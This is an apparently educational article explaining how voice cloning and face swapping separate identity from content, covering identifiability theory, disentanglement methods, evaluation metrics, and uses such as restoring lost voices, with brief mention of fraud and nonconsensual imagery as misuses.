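# Voice cloning and image manipulation: separating identity from content, and the misuse and consent problems that follow

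## Recordings and pictures as mixtures of hidden factors

Voice cloning produces new speech in a particular person's voice. Image manipulation alters a picture to show a different person, or the same person with another expression, pose or outfit. A recording combines a voice with the words spoken, and a photograph combines a face with a pose, clothes and lighting. Software that can separate one of these factors from the rest can combine it with something new, such as a politician's voice with a sentence the politician never spoke. Film studios use this for dubbing, and some people who have lost their speech use it to get their own voice back. Fraudsters use it for impersonation. Others use it to make nonconsensual intimate images, which are sexual or nude pictures of a real person, genuine or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent.

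### One sentence and one portrait

Suppose a woman records the sentence "I'll call you on Tuesday" on her phone, in her kitchen. The recording contains the words, her accent and her timbre, which is the colouring that her vocal folds, throat and mouth give to every sound she makes. It also contains her prosody, the pitch and rhythm from which a listener can tell whether she is promising or threatening. The hum of the fridge, the echo off the tiles and the effects of a cheap microphone are in the recording too. Each of these sources of variation is a *factor*, and the recording that combines them is a *mixture*. A portrait of her is also a mixture, of her identity, her expression, the angle of her head, her clothes and the light from the window.

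The phone stores none of these factors separately. An audio file is a sequence of air-pressure measurements, thousands per second, and a photograph is a grid of colour values. Every factor affects the same numbers, so you can't remove the accent by deleting one part of the file.

Phoneticians describe a vowel by its formants, the frequency bands in which the vocal tract concentrates energy. The lowest two are usually enough to tell one vowel from another, but they vary from person to person. One talker's vowel in "heed" can have the same two formant values as another talker's vowel in "hid" (Luthra, 2023, *Why are listeners hindered by talker variability?*), so those values alone identify neither the word nor the speaker.

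Bradlow, Kim and Blasingame (2017), in *Language-independent talker-specificity in first-language and second-language speech production*, review evidence that every acoustic dimension of speech carries information about both the words and the voice. In one experiment they describe, researchers replaced speech with a few gliding tones, which removed the sound of the voice but kept the movement of the speech sounds, and listeners could still identify the talkers. Their own study of 86 bilinguals, who had ten first languages between them, found that people who spoke quickly in their first language also tended to speak quickly in English, so tempo is partly a personal trait. The review *Individual variation in suprasegmental perception* adds that listeners can pick out talkers by prosody alone, and that average pitch and its movement are especially useful cues.

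Pitch also depends partly on the words. Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis*, trained a generator to rebuild speech from an estimate of which speech sound occurs at each moment, with no information about the speaker or the melody. The pitch contour of the rebuilt speech still correlated with the original's at about 0.3. They conclude that the correlation cannot reach zero, because what a person says constrains the shape of the contour.

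The factor that matters most to a human viewer may have little effect on a picture's pixel values. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, photographed 25 men under tightly controlled conditions, with the light coming from the left in one picture and from the right in another, and then compared the pictures' grey values directly. Moving the light changed a picture more than changing the man did, so the comparison failed for all 25 faces and confused each of them with all the others. The researchers also tried 107 ways of processing the images first, such as reducing them to edges, and the best of these still failed on a fifth of the faces. Human observers did considerably better under the same conditions, so the pictures do contain the identity, even though simple pixel comparisons do not recover it. An earlier conference paper, Moses, Adini and Ullman (1994), in *Face Recognition*,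 found that a change of viewpoint also almost always outweighed a change of person.

### Taking a mixture apart and recombining it

Attempts to separate a mixture into two factors predate today's neural networks. *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models* (Tenenbaum and Freeman, 2000) describes a grid with a different font in each row and a different letter in each column. A program that sees the whole grid can learn what all the A's have in common and what each font does to every letter. Given a few letters in an unfamiliar font, it can then name them, draw the missing ones, or redraw them in a font it knows. The model represents style as one list of numbers and content as another, and multiplies the two to produce the observation. The paper applies this approach to vowels from many speakers, typefaces, and faces under new lighting.

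*Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable* (Shaham, Katz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *analysis*, which recovers a hidden factor from the mixture, from *synthesis*, which combines the recovered factor with a new value of the other one. In its example of pure analysis, a doctor wants to isolate the fetal heartbeat during childbirth. Electrodes on the mother's abdomen pick up both heartbeats, while electrodes on her chest pick up only hers. The mother's signal is the *condition*, a factor known for each example. In speech recordings, the condition is usually a label that identifies the speaker, and the aim is mostly synthesis, which combines the same words with a different label.

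A *code* is the internal representation that a program computes from a recording or picture. *Disentanglement* means splitting a mixture into codes that each carry one factor and little of the others. *Recombination* produces a new recording or picture by combining one example's code for one factor with another example's code for a different factor. *Leakage* is information about a factor that survives in a code meant to exclude it. *Identifiability* concerns whether the data can determine the hidden factors, up to a harmless relabelling. Shaham and colleagues answer this question for an idealised case in which an unknown but reversible function mixes two independent factors.

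Real speech meets the independence condition only roughly. Shaham and colleagues assign pitch and timbre to the speaker, and rhythm and volume to the content, but the findings on speaking rate and pitch contours partly contradict this division. Whether the approximation is good enough depends on how much error a given use can tolerate.

Successful recombination can also make a separation look more complete than it is. *TTSonic* (2026) describes a speech generator trained only on matched pairs, with the words and the voice taken from the same recording. When given the words of one speaker and the voice of another, the generator produced converted speech, which the paper presents as evidence that the system separates content from voice. But a generator that receives the voice through a separate channel may learn to ignore any traces of the first speaker that remain in the code for the words.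 Torres and colleagues withheld the voice from their generator for this reason, so that any trace of the speaker in its output must have come through the code.

### The building blocks

An *encoder* is a neural network that turns a recording or picture into a code, usually a list of numbers or a sequence of such lists. A *decoder* turns a code into a recording or picture. An *autoencoder* is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the output matches the input. The training needs no labels because each example serves as its own correct answer, but it does not by itself require the code to keep one factor separate from another.

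An *embedding* represents something as a list of numbers, with similar things getting similar lists. A *speaker embedding* gives recordings of the same person similar lists, whatever the person says, and face-recognition networks do the same for photographs. Engineers often grade a recogniser by its *equal error rate*, the error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Random guessing gives a rate of 50 per cent. On genuine recordings, the speaker recogniser that Torres and colleagues used had an equal error rate of 0.5 per cent.

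A *discriminator* is a network trained against another network. In the common version, a generative adversarial network (GAN), the discriminator learns to distinguish real pictures from generated ones while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Shaham and colleagues instead train a discriminator to identify the speaker from the code, and train the encoder to produce codes from which the discriminator can't do so.

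Two kinds of generator dominate current systems. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. It generates new output by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text, an embedding or another picture. A *language model over audio tokens* relies on an encoder that converts sound into a sequence of symbols, or tokens, from a fixed set. The model learns to predict the next token, and a decoder turns the predicted sequence back into sound. Given a few seconds of someone's voice and a new text, the model generates speech of that text in the same voice.

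### What each task keeps and what it replaces

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) classifies voice techniques by their input. *Voice conversion* starts from an existing recording and changes the voice while keeping the words. Voice cloning, as the survey uses the term, starts from a written text and a sample of the voice. In everyday use, cloning covers both, since either produces new speech in a particular person's voice. The *source speaker* supplies the words, and the *target speaker* is the person whose voice the system copies.

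*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for pictures. *Face swapping* puts one person's identity into a picture of another and keeps that picture's pose, expression, lighting and background. *Face reenactment* keeps the identity and takes pose and expression from elsewhere. *Attribute editing* changes features such as hair and keeps both identity and expression. The voice and face literatures use "source" and "target" in opposite ways. In face swapping, the source is the person whose identity the system copies.

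| Task | Kept | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | Words, usually also pitch movement and rhythm | Voice |
| Cloning from text | Voice of the target speaker | Words, which come from the text |
| Prosody conversion | Words and voice | Pitch movement and rhythm |
| Face swapping | Pose, expression, light, background | Identity |
| Face reenactment | Identity | Pose and expression |
| Attribute editing | Identity and expression | One feature, such as hair |

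Engineers choose where one factor ends and another begins. In *MSR-Codec* (2025), swapping only the speaker embedding moved the timbre to the target speaker but left the average pitch close to the source speaker's. Moving the pitch as well took a second swap. The test used only eight target speakers, but it shows that how much of a person's voice gets copied depends on which codes the engineer swaps. Pictures can be divided this way too. *CanonSwap* (2025) splits a face into appearance and motion, so a user can put a new face on an old performance or carry the expressions over too.

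### From paired recordings to a few seconds of audio

The statistical voice conversion systems of around 2007, which Sun and colleagues trace in their survey, needed recordings of the source and target speakers reading the same material. Engineers aligned these recordings and fitted a mapping from one voice to the other. Text-to-speech systems of the 1990s had a similar limit, because they joined recorded fragments of one person's speech and so needed a new database for each new voice. In 2016 Google's WaveNet showed that a neural network could generate a convincing waveform directly.

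Face swapping reached the public in 2017, when an anonymous internet user posted altered videos under the name "deepfakes". A *deepfake* now means any synthetic or altered recording, picture or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Li and colleagues describe the original method as training one shared encoder with two decoders, one for each person. The encoder learns what faces have in common, and each decoder learns to draw one person's face. To swap faces, the encoder converts a picture of the first person into a code, and the second person's decoder uses that code to draw the second person's face with the first person's pose and expression. The method needs a new training run for every pair of people.

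In 2018, speaker embeddings removed the need to retrain a voice generator for each new speaker. A network already trained to recognise speakers could summarise a new voice as a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which a single generator could use to speak in that voice. The embedding captured emotion and prosody poorly, and background noise or traces of the spoken words could leak into it. Face-swapping systems similarly used embeddings from face-recognition networks, so they could work from one photograph of a person instead of a large collection. By 2023, language models over audio tokens could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

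According to *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a report by the video company HeyGen, current systems can read a script in dozens of languages using a voice cloned from a recorded sample, and the leading ones differ by fractions of a percentage point in how accurately they reproduce the text. Most still copy the sound of the microphone and room along with the voice, so a clone from a phone recording sounds like a phone recording. HeyGen's own system takes the voice from the recording, and the delivery and acoustics from a picture of the speaker in a scene.

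### Legitimate uses

Much of the demand is for ordinary uses. Sun and colleagues list dubbing, games and personal assistants. Li and colleagues add virtual avatars and privacy protection, where a swapped face can hide a real one. Phone makers sell a mild form of face swapping. *PicturePerfect* (2026) cites Google's Best Take and similar features from Oppo, Huawei and OnePlus, which replace a face with a better shot of the same person.

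Sarah Ezekiel, a London artist, lost her speech to motor neurone disease at 34 and spoke through a machine with a robotic voice for 25 years. AFP's *AI helps UK woman rediscover lost voice after 25 years* (2025) reported in August 2025 that her own voice had been rebuilt from eight seconds of an old home video. A television was playing in the background, so one tool isolated her voice from the noise, and a second, trained on many human voices, filled in what the clip lacked. The result kept her London accent and a slight lisp, according to The Sun Malaysia's *AI restores UK woman's original voice after 25 years of silence*. The evidence for the likeness is personal testimony. A friend who knew her before the illness vouched for it, but Ezekiel told the BBC, in *MND left her without a voice*, that she could no longer really remember how she had sounded.

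Casey Harrell, an American with ALS, the most common form of the same disease, speaks through a system that takes his words and his voice from different sources. A brain implant from the University of California, Davis, decodes his attempts to speak into text, and a computer reads the text in a copy of his former voice, which engineers built from recordings he made before the disease damaged his speech. Ya Libnan's *AI helped a man with ALS speak nearly two million words* (2026) reports, from a study published in June 2026, that in just under two years he produced over 183,000 sentences with the system at home, where his total use came to more than 3,800 hours. Tech Times UK's *Brain Implant Helps ALS Patient Speak Again as Daughter Rediscovers the Voice* (2026) notes that he did this without researchers operating the system.

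A cloned voice may have a practical advantage for people who depend on one. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) describes research in which clones made from a few seconds of speech were easier to understand in noise than human voices, though the researchers do not know why.

Ezekiel and Harrell each use a copy of their own voice. A commercial service that accepts samples from anyone cannot assume that each sample is the user's own voice, so some services add a *consent check*, a step in which they try to confirm that the person whose voice or likeness they copy has agreed to it.

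## When a hidden factor can be recovered

An encoder will compute some code from any recording, but that code can capture the factor an engineer wants only if the recordings determine that factor. Statisticians first worked out when this is possible for a simpler problem, in which several sensors pick up the same signals at different strengths.

### Linear mixtures

Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone picks up both voices, the nearer one more loudly, so each signal is a weighted sum of the two. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) can recover both voices from the two signals even when the weights are unknown. Its model is x = As, where s lists the hidden sources, x lists the measurements and A is an invertible matrix of weights.

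ICA needs sources that are statistically independent, and at most one of them may be Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the reasons. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal spread, plotted against each other, form a round cloud of points. The cloud looks the same when rotated, so countless blends of the sources fit the data as well as the true sources do. Two independent sources with evenly spread values form a square, which looks different when rotated. An algorithm can find non-Gaussian sources by searching for the combinations of measurements that look least like a bell curve, because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves.

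Independent component analysis (ICA) cannot determine the order of the sources or their volume. For example, a loud voice with a small weight gives the same measurements as a quiet voice with a large one. Identifiability allows for these ambiguities, which are harmless.

Strictly, a model is identifiable if different settings of its unknowns always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen and colleagues give an example of a model that is not identifiable, in which a computer simulates a coin toss. It draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses could distinguish a mean and spread of 1 from a mean and spread of 2.

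### Nonlinear mixtures

The vocal tract filters every sound that the vocal folds make, and the light in a photograph scales the colour of every surface, so the hidden factors do not simply add together. The general model is therefore x = f(s), where x is the recording or image, s is the set of hidden factors, and f can be any smooth, reversible function.

With that much freedom, independence no longer singles out the true sources. Georges Darmois proved this with a construction in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. If the two measurements are height and weight, for example, we can replace each person's weight with its rank among people of the same height, so that someone heavier than 30 per cent of them gets the rank 0.3. The ranks run evenly from 0 to 1 at every height, so rank and height are independent, and together they still determine the weight. We could also start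 from weight, or from height plus half the weight, and build a matching rank. Each starting point gives two independent "sources" that reproduce the data exactly. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps either, because a further stretch can give each source any distribution.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentanglement. For any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, infinitely many reversible functions produce new factors with exactly the same distribution, each of which depends on every old factor. An algorithm trained only on the pictures cannot tell which set of factors produced them, so its code must be entangled with respect to at least one set.

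The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data, but real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Researchers call the assumptions about such structure that are built into a method its *inductive biases*. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how much the biases of existing methods help. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, an autoencoder with random codes whose training pushes the overall distribution of codes towards a simple fixed shape. They ran each variant at six strengths of its extra penalty, with 50 random seeds, on seven sets of simple pictures whose true factors they knew. All the models shared one network design, and the researchers scored them on six measures of disentanglement.

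The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases a good seed with a poor setting beat a bad seed with a good one. The researchers also could not pick out the good models without labels, since label-free measures such as reconstruction error showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Settings that had worked on a different data set by a different measure matched or beat randomly chosen ones only 54.9 per cent of the time.

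Two further findings weaken the case for these methods. Most of them removed correlations between the randomly sampled codes but left correlations between the codes' average values, which users normally take as the representation. Classifiers also did not reliably learn from fewer examples when disentanglement scores were higher. The experiments used toy-like pictures and few penalty strengths, so other methods might do better. Still, an engineer without labels could train several models, including one that separates the factors well, and have no way to tell which one it was.

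### Using a known factor to find a hidden one

When a recording is labelled with its speaker, one of the factors is already known. In a 2022 paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Shaham and colleagues write their idealised case as X = f(S, T), where X is the recording, S is the hidden source, such as the words, and T is the known condition, such as the speaker. The function f is unknown but reversible, and S and T are independent, so knowing who speaks gives no clue to what they say.

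An encoder E computes a code S′, a decoder D rebuilds the recording from the code and the label, and the discriminator g tries to guess the label from the code. The encoder and decoder train together to minimise

R(x, D(E(x), t)) − λ · L(t, g(E(x)))

where R is the difference between the original and the rebuilt recording, L is the discriminator's error, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The discriminator trains at the same time to make L small. Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when the discriminator fails, while the reconstruction term penalises it for discarding anything the decoder needs. The decoder receives the speaker's label separately, so the encoder can drop the speaker from the code at no cost. If training reaches its ideal end point, the discriminator can only guess.

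Shaham and colleagues prove that such a code keeps all the information in S if the decoder rebuilds every recording perfectly and S′ is independent of T. The proof uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The entropies of independent variables add up, and anything computed from a variable has at most that variable's entropy.

1. Since f is reversible, knowing X is the same as knowing both S and T, so H(X) = H(S) + H(T).
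2. The decoder computes X from S′ and T, so H(X) is at most H(S′) + H(T).
3. Both S′ and T can be computed from X, so H(S′) + H(T) is at most H(X).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give H(X) = H(S′) + H(T), and comparison with step 1 gives H(S′) = H(S).
5. Anyone who has the code and the speaker's label can run the decoder, obtain X and read S from it. Given T, the code therefore removes all uncertainty about S.

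In symbols, I(S; S′ | T) = H(S) = H(S′), where the first term is the information that the code S′ gives about S to someone who already knows T.

These conditions are hard to meet. Reconstruction must be perfect on new recordings as well as on the training set, and Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that training often doesn't achieve this. Their model also has no noise, whereas every phone recording has some. The code must be exactly independent of the speaker, but failing to detect dependence with a discriminator doesn't prove there is none. S and T themselves must also be independent, which is only roughly true of words and voices.

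### A code that meets every condition and swaps the words

Even when every condition holds, the lemma does not guarantee correct recombination. The following example is derived from the lemma's conditions, not taken from the paper. Let S be "yes" or "no" and T be speaker A or speaker B, with all four combinations equally likely. "Yes" and B are coded as 1, and "no" and A as 0. Let the encoder output S XOR T, which is 1 when the two digits differ and 0 when they match.

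| Speaker | Word | Code | Output with the other speaker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | B says "no" |
| A | no | 0 | B says "yes" |
| B | yes | 0 | A says "no" |
| B | no | 1 | A says "yes" |

The code is 1 half the time for both A and B, so it is independent of the speaker and the discriminator does no better than chance. The code and the label together determine the word, so reconstruction is perfect. H(S) and H(S′) are both one bit, as the lemma requires. Yet if you encode A's "yes" and decode it with B's label, the output is B's voice saying "no".

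The lemma guarantees only that the code identifies the word once the speaker is known. Words and codes match one to one for each speaker, but the matching can differ between speakers. In this example, the code carries no information about the word without the speaker label. The number of possible mismatches grows quickly with the number of words. With ten equally likely words and two speakers, the lemma allows 3,628,800 ways for the speakers' words to share codes, and only one gives every word the same code for both speakers.

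Unequal word frequencies make the words easier to recover. If both speakers said "yes" 60 per cent of the time, the XOR code would be 1 in 60 per cent of A's recordings and 40 per cent of B's, and the discriminator could use the difference to tell the speakers apart. Only words with equal probabilities can be swapped without the discriminator detecting it. A theorem in *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) has a matching condition. It concerns an autoencoder that learns from pairs of pictures known to share one factor, such as two views of the same car. The pairs are enough to recover the shared factor, the type of car, up to relabelling, but the other factor, the viewpoint, may remain ambiguous if at least two of its values are equally likely.

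Szabó and colleagues give an example with two types of car, where every viewing angle is equally likely. An encoder could record the angle correctly for one type and mirrored for the other. The recorded angles would still be equally common for both types, and every picture would still be reconstructed correctly. But if you transferred the viewpoint from one type to the other, a car seen from the left would become a car seen from the right. They call this the *reference ambiguity*, because each type of car ends up with its own frame of reference.

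Their setting is part of wider work on content and style, which divides the hidden factors into a part that examples share and a part that varies. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) addresses the harder case where the number of variables in each part is unknown.

### How a system can learn the right match

A discriminator that rejects unrealistic output does not solve the problem, because a wrong match can still be realistic, such as a recording of B saying "no" or a picture of a car from the right. The information that identifies the correct match has to come from somewhere else.

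The network itself may help make a hidden factor recoverable. Two people saying "yes" make similar sounds, so a network that applies the same simple operations to both recordings will tend to give them similar codes. To scramble the codes, it would need different rules for each speaker. Szabó and colleagues often saw no reference ambiguity on synthetic pictures, although it did appear in some experiments. This tendency doesn't guarantee recovery, and the influence of the random seed in the 12,000-model study is a reason for caution.

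An engineer can also decide in advance what the code represents. If the code is an estimate of the speech sounds, as in the experiment by Torres and colleagues, a "yes" has roughly the same code whoever says it. This requires the recogniser that makes the estimates to work equally well for every voice.

The most direct remedy is to train on swapped examples with known answers. If the training data includes A and B saying the same sentence, the system can encode A's version, decode it with B's label and compare the result with B's own recording. The XOR code would fail the first such test. The older voice conversion systems already had this information because they were trained on matched recordings.

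A few matched examples may be enough to recover a hidden factor. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) studies unpaired translation, in which a system learns to convert one kind of picture into another from two unmatched collections. For example, a system that turns handwritten digits into printed ones typically learns a reversible function whose outputs have the same distribution as real printed digits. A function that turns handwritten 2s into printed 9s can also meet this condition. In the paper's simplified illustration, the digits follow a bell curve with mean μ. Replacing x with 2μ − x flips the curve around its mean and leaves its shape unchanged, so a translator that flips its input first matches the target distribution as well as the correct one does.

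In Shrestha and colleagues' demonstration, existing methods turned a 7 into a different rotated digit. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) shows the same kind of error in translators trained with a discriminator and in those based on flow matching, a technique related to diffusion models. One known remedy is to sort both collections by an attribute and require their distributions to match within each group, since a scramble must then preserve every group's distribution. This requires a label for every example.

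Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single matched pair can replace those labels if, for every input feature, there is a set of outputs that have only that feature as a common influence. Training searches for the function with the fewest links between inputs and outputs among those that match the distributions and the pair. When the condition on shared influences holds, the result can differ from the true function only by reordering the features and distorting each one separately. Matching the distributions leaves finitely many such distortions, and a randomly drawn pair rules out all the wrong ones with probability one. For pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, the researchers report that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results.

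The sparsity condition matters here. In the yes/no example, one matched pair is enough to identify both words, because fixing "yes" also fixes "no". With ten equally likely words and no further assumption, one pair identifies only one word, and the other nine can still be swapped with one another.

### Tests on signals and pictures

Shaham and colleagues tested their method on several kinds of data besides voices. The fetal heartbeat recordings are the best check on recovery, because ultrasound showed when the fetal heart beat. The strength of the fetal rhythm relative to the mother's averaged 0.30 in the raw abdominal signals and 1.84 in the codes the method produced, compared with 1.32 for the best of four other methods. Results varied a great deal between recordings, and in some the method did worse than a competitor.

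The researchers tested this on pictures of a toy bulldog and a toy bunny, each rotating on its own disc at its own speed. One camera saw both toys and the other saw only the bulldog. The first camera's picture was X, the second's was T, and the bunny's angle was the hidden factor. The discriminator learned to distinguish codes paired with their own bulldog picture from codes paired with a bulldog picture taken at another time. After training, the researchers gave the decoder one picture's code and a bulldog picture from another moment. In the example they show, the bulldog turned to its new angle and the bunny kept its old one. The system could not have done this by pasting the bulldog in, because the two cameras had different viewpoints. The evidence is visual, with no measured error across the test pictures.

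In a second picture test, they coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue at random. When colour was the known condition, the assumptions held by design, and the system changed a digit's colour cleanly while keeping its shape. When the digit was the condition instead, the code had to hold the colour and the style of handwriting, and the conversions were somewhat worse. Shaham and colleagues point out that handwriting is not fully independent of the digit, since people often write a 1 at a slant.

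These successes are also relevant to the XOR problem. The digit system used an additional discriminator to check whether recoloured digits looked real, but a red 7 that became a realistic blue 2 could have passed that check. The system still preserved the digits' shapes, which suggests that the network's own biases led it to the correct match. This was an easy case because a digit's outline is the same in every colour.

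The researchers used "orange" or "apple" as the condition, and when they decoded pictures of oranges with the label "apple", they got red oranges instead of apples. Their explanation is that the label also separates orange things from red things, and that a change of colour is the simpler description of the difference. Editing one attribute of a face can similarly change other attributes that usually accompany it.

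The red oranges are a different kind of failure from the XOR code. Under the lemma's conditions, codes from oranges and codes from apples have the same distribution, and the decoder turns apple codes into real apple pictures. An orange decoded as an apple would therefore have to look like a real apple, though perhaps the wrong one. Since the outputs still looked like oranges, the code must have kept some features of the fruit. A perfect discriminator would have detected this leakage.

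### Other assumptions that make factors recoverable

Hyvärinen and colleagues review theorems that get around the impossibility results by using dependence over time, without knowing any factor outright. If each hidden source is a signal that depends on its own past, the sources must be independent of each other at every time lag, which rules out far more false solutions than independence at a single moment.

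Another group of theorems assumes that the sources' distributions change from one segment of a recording to the next while the mixing function stays the same. The log density of the data in each segment is a sum of terms for the sources and one term for the distortion that the mixing causes. The distortion term is the same in every segment, so subtracting one segment's log density from another's cancels it. This leaves a linear relation between the true and estimated sources, each passed through its own function, and ordinary ICA can solve it. The proof needs more segments than sources and enough variation between segments. Researchers can replace the segment number with any observed *auxiliary variable* that changes the sources' distributions, such as the subject in a medical study.

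Shaham and colleagues place their own model in this framework, with the known condition as the auxiliary variable. But the XOR problem remains. The framework's proofs require the sources' distributions to change with the auxiliary variable, and because S and T are independent, the words have the same distribution for every speaker. The subtraction then leaves nothing from which to recover S. If speakers do differ in what they say, the difference could help identify the words, but it would also violate the independence assumption that the entropy proof needs.

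In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (June 2026), Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer proposed a way to recover hidden factors without labels. They define a factor by its effect on the data. Changing one factor slightly moves the picture in some direction in the space of all pictures, and their main assumption, which they call *functional orthogonality*, is that the directions for different factors are always at right angles to each other. The function that generates the data must also be reversible and analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and varying several factors together must reveal no interaction that varying them one at a time would miss.

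Recovering the factors then requires one of two further conditions. The first is that the factors are statistically independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and the generating function is well behaved at the extremes of each factor's range. The second allows the factors to depend on each other, but their ranges must be bounded and every combination of values must be possible. The paper's example is a ball on a field, whose position can be described by left-right and forward-back coordinates or by distance and direction from a fixed point. In both descriptions, the two factors have effects at right angles. On a rectangular field, the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so not every combination of distance and direction is possible, and the second condition selects the left-right and forward-back coordinates.

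Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Across 720 models, those with and without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data equally well, but those without it consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly. They also removed the built-in tendency towards orthogonality from a standard variational autoencoder, and its score on a common disentanglement measure fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on one set of simple pictures.

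The result is compatible with the theorem by Locatello and colleagues because the theorem concerns arbitrary generating functions, while Simon and colleagues consider a much narrower class. They do not establish whether speech and photographs belong to that class. They define factors as orthogonal, so they do not test whether familiar factors such as voice or identity are orthogonal.

Pitch shows the difficulty of assuming that voice and delivery are orthogonal, or at right angles. Raising a speaker's average pitch lifts the whole pitch contour, while turning a statement into a question lifts the end of it. These changes overlap, so they are not orthogonal. They become orthogonal only if you define intonation as the deviation from the speaker's average, which means choosing the boundary between voice and delivery to make the assumption hold. Simon and colleagues also describe enforcing orthogonality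 efficiently on very high-dimensional data as an open problem.

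## Removing the speaker from speech

A voice converter needs a *content code*, which keeps the words of a recording and drops the voice. It computes this code from the source speaker's recording, adds a description of the target speaker's voice, and decodes the two into new speech. Engineers obtain content codes by training against a discriminator, making the code very small, using features from a speech recogniser, altering the input, or using a codec that stores content and voice separately. Most current systems combine several of these methods, and all of them leave some trace of the source speaker.

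### Measuring what is left of the voice

Almost every test of a converter measures *word error rate* and *speaker similarity*. To find the word error rate, researchers transcribe the converted recording with a speech recogniser, then divide the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words in the correct transcript. To find speaker similarity, they compare the speaker embedding of the converted speech with that of a genuine recording of the target speaker. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. In the English tests in *TTSonic*, genuine recordings of the same person scored 0.73 against each other on average, while unconverted source recordings scored 0.09 against the target speaker.

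A voice converter can preserve the words of a recording almost perfectly while largely failing to change the voice. In *MeanVoiceFlow2*, Kaneko, Kameoka and colleagues (2026) trained one version of their converter only to rebuild its own input, and another that also learned from converted examples. The first version got 0.1 per cent of characters wrong, against 1.5 per cent for the second. But its similarity to the target speaker was 0.641, against 0.885, because it had mostly learned to copy the source recording, including the voice.

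Researchers need to measure leakage separately. They can compare the output with the source speaker's voice instead of the target's, or check whether it still follows the source speaker's pitch. They can also run a speaker recogniser on the code. An equal error rate of 50 per cent would mean that this recogniser found nothing in the code to identify the speaker.

### A discriminator that names the speaker

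The discriminator method trains an encoder so that a second network cannot identify the speaker from the encoder's output. The method needs speaker labels but no transcripts or matched sentences. To convert a recording, the user gives the decoder a different speaker's label.

Shaham and colleagues tested this on 30 English speakers from VCTK, a public collection of 109 speakers with various accents. They converted spectrograms, which show the energy in each frequency band over time, and a separate pretrained network turned the results back into sound. They scored the output by *mel cepstral distortion*, the difference in spectral shape between a converted sentence and the target speaker's own recording of it, measured after stretching the two to line up in time. Lower is better. Their method averaged 6.27, and six earlier systems scored between 7.56 and 9.19.

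Shaham and colleagues copied the scores of those six systems from two earlier papers, so differences in test sentences or speakers may explain part of the gap. All 30 speakers were in the training data. The decoder looks up each voice in a table with one entry per speaker, so it can't produce a voice that isn't in the table. The test doesn't measure word error rate, or measure leakage directly, but it does bear on the word-swapping problem from the previous section, because a system that turned one speaker's "yes" into another's "no" would score badly against a real recording of "yes".

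When this method fails, it is usually because the code still contains speaker information that the discriminator misses but a stronger network, or one trained for longer on the finished code, can detect. Later systems therefore tend to combine a discriminator with other safeguards.

### A very small code

Another approach limits how much the code can hold. *RT-VC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoVC (2019) as one of the earliest converters that worked for speakers outside its training data. AutoVC is an autoencoder with a *bottleneck*, a code too small to hold everything in the recording. The decoder receives the voice separately as a speaker embedding, so the encoder can use its limited space for the words. If the bottleneck is too wide, the voice leaks through, and if it is too narrow, the code loses words.

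The width is hard to set because a speaker's identity takes so few bits. An ordinary recording, with 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, uses 256,000 bits per second. TTSonic's code uses at most 350 bits per second, with 25 symbols per second from a list of 16,384. But naming one speaker out of 30 takes only about five bits, and naming one person out of everyone alive takes about 33, so any code large enough to carry a sentence can also carry the speaker's identity.

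The bottleneck removes the voice only because the encoder can improve the reconstruction more by using its limited space for words. A speaker embedding never describes a voice completely, so an encoder with spare space can improve the reconstruction by including the missing details of the voice, and training encourages this leakage.

A bottleneck also tends to discard pitch and rhythm, so some converters must measure them separately and add them back. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-VC* that measuring pitch slows down live conversion, because a stable estimate often requires hearing a little of the speech that follows. One such system, StreamVC, waits for 60 milliseconds of future audio.

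### Features from pretrained speech networks

Engineers can take an encoder from a network that already handles speech instead of training one from scratch. Some use speech recognisers, which learn from transcribed recordings. Others use *self-supervised* networks such as HuBERT and WavLM, which learn from recordings without transcripts by predicting hidden parts of the signal. The engineer feeds in a recording and takes the numbers in one of the network's inner layers as features. Many systems then *quantise* these features, replacing each one with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so that the code becomes a sequence of tokens.

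TTSonic trained a speech recogniser and placed the quantiser at different depths. The word error rate was 7.16 per cent after layer 6, fell to 6.17 per cent after layer 18, and rose to 7.06 per cent after layer 30.

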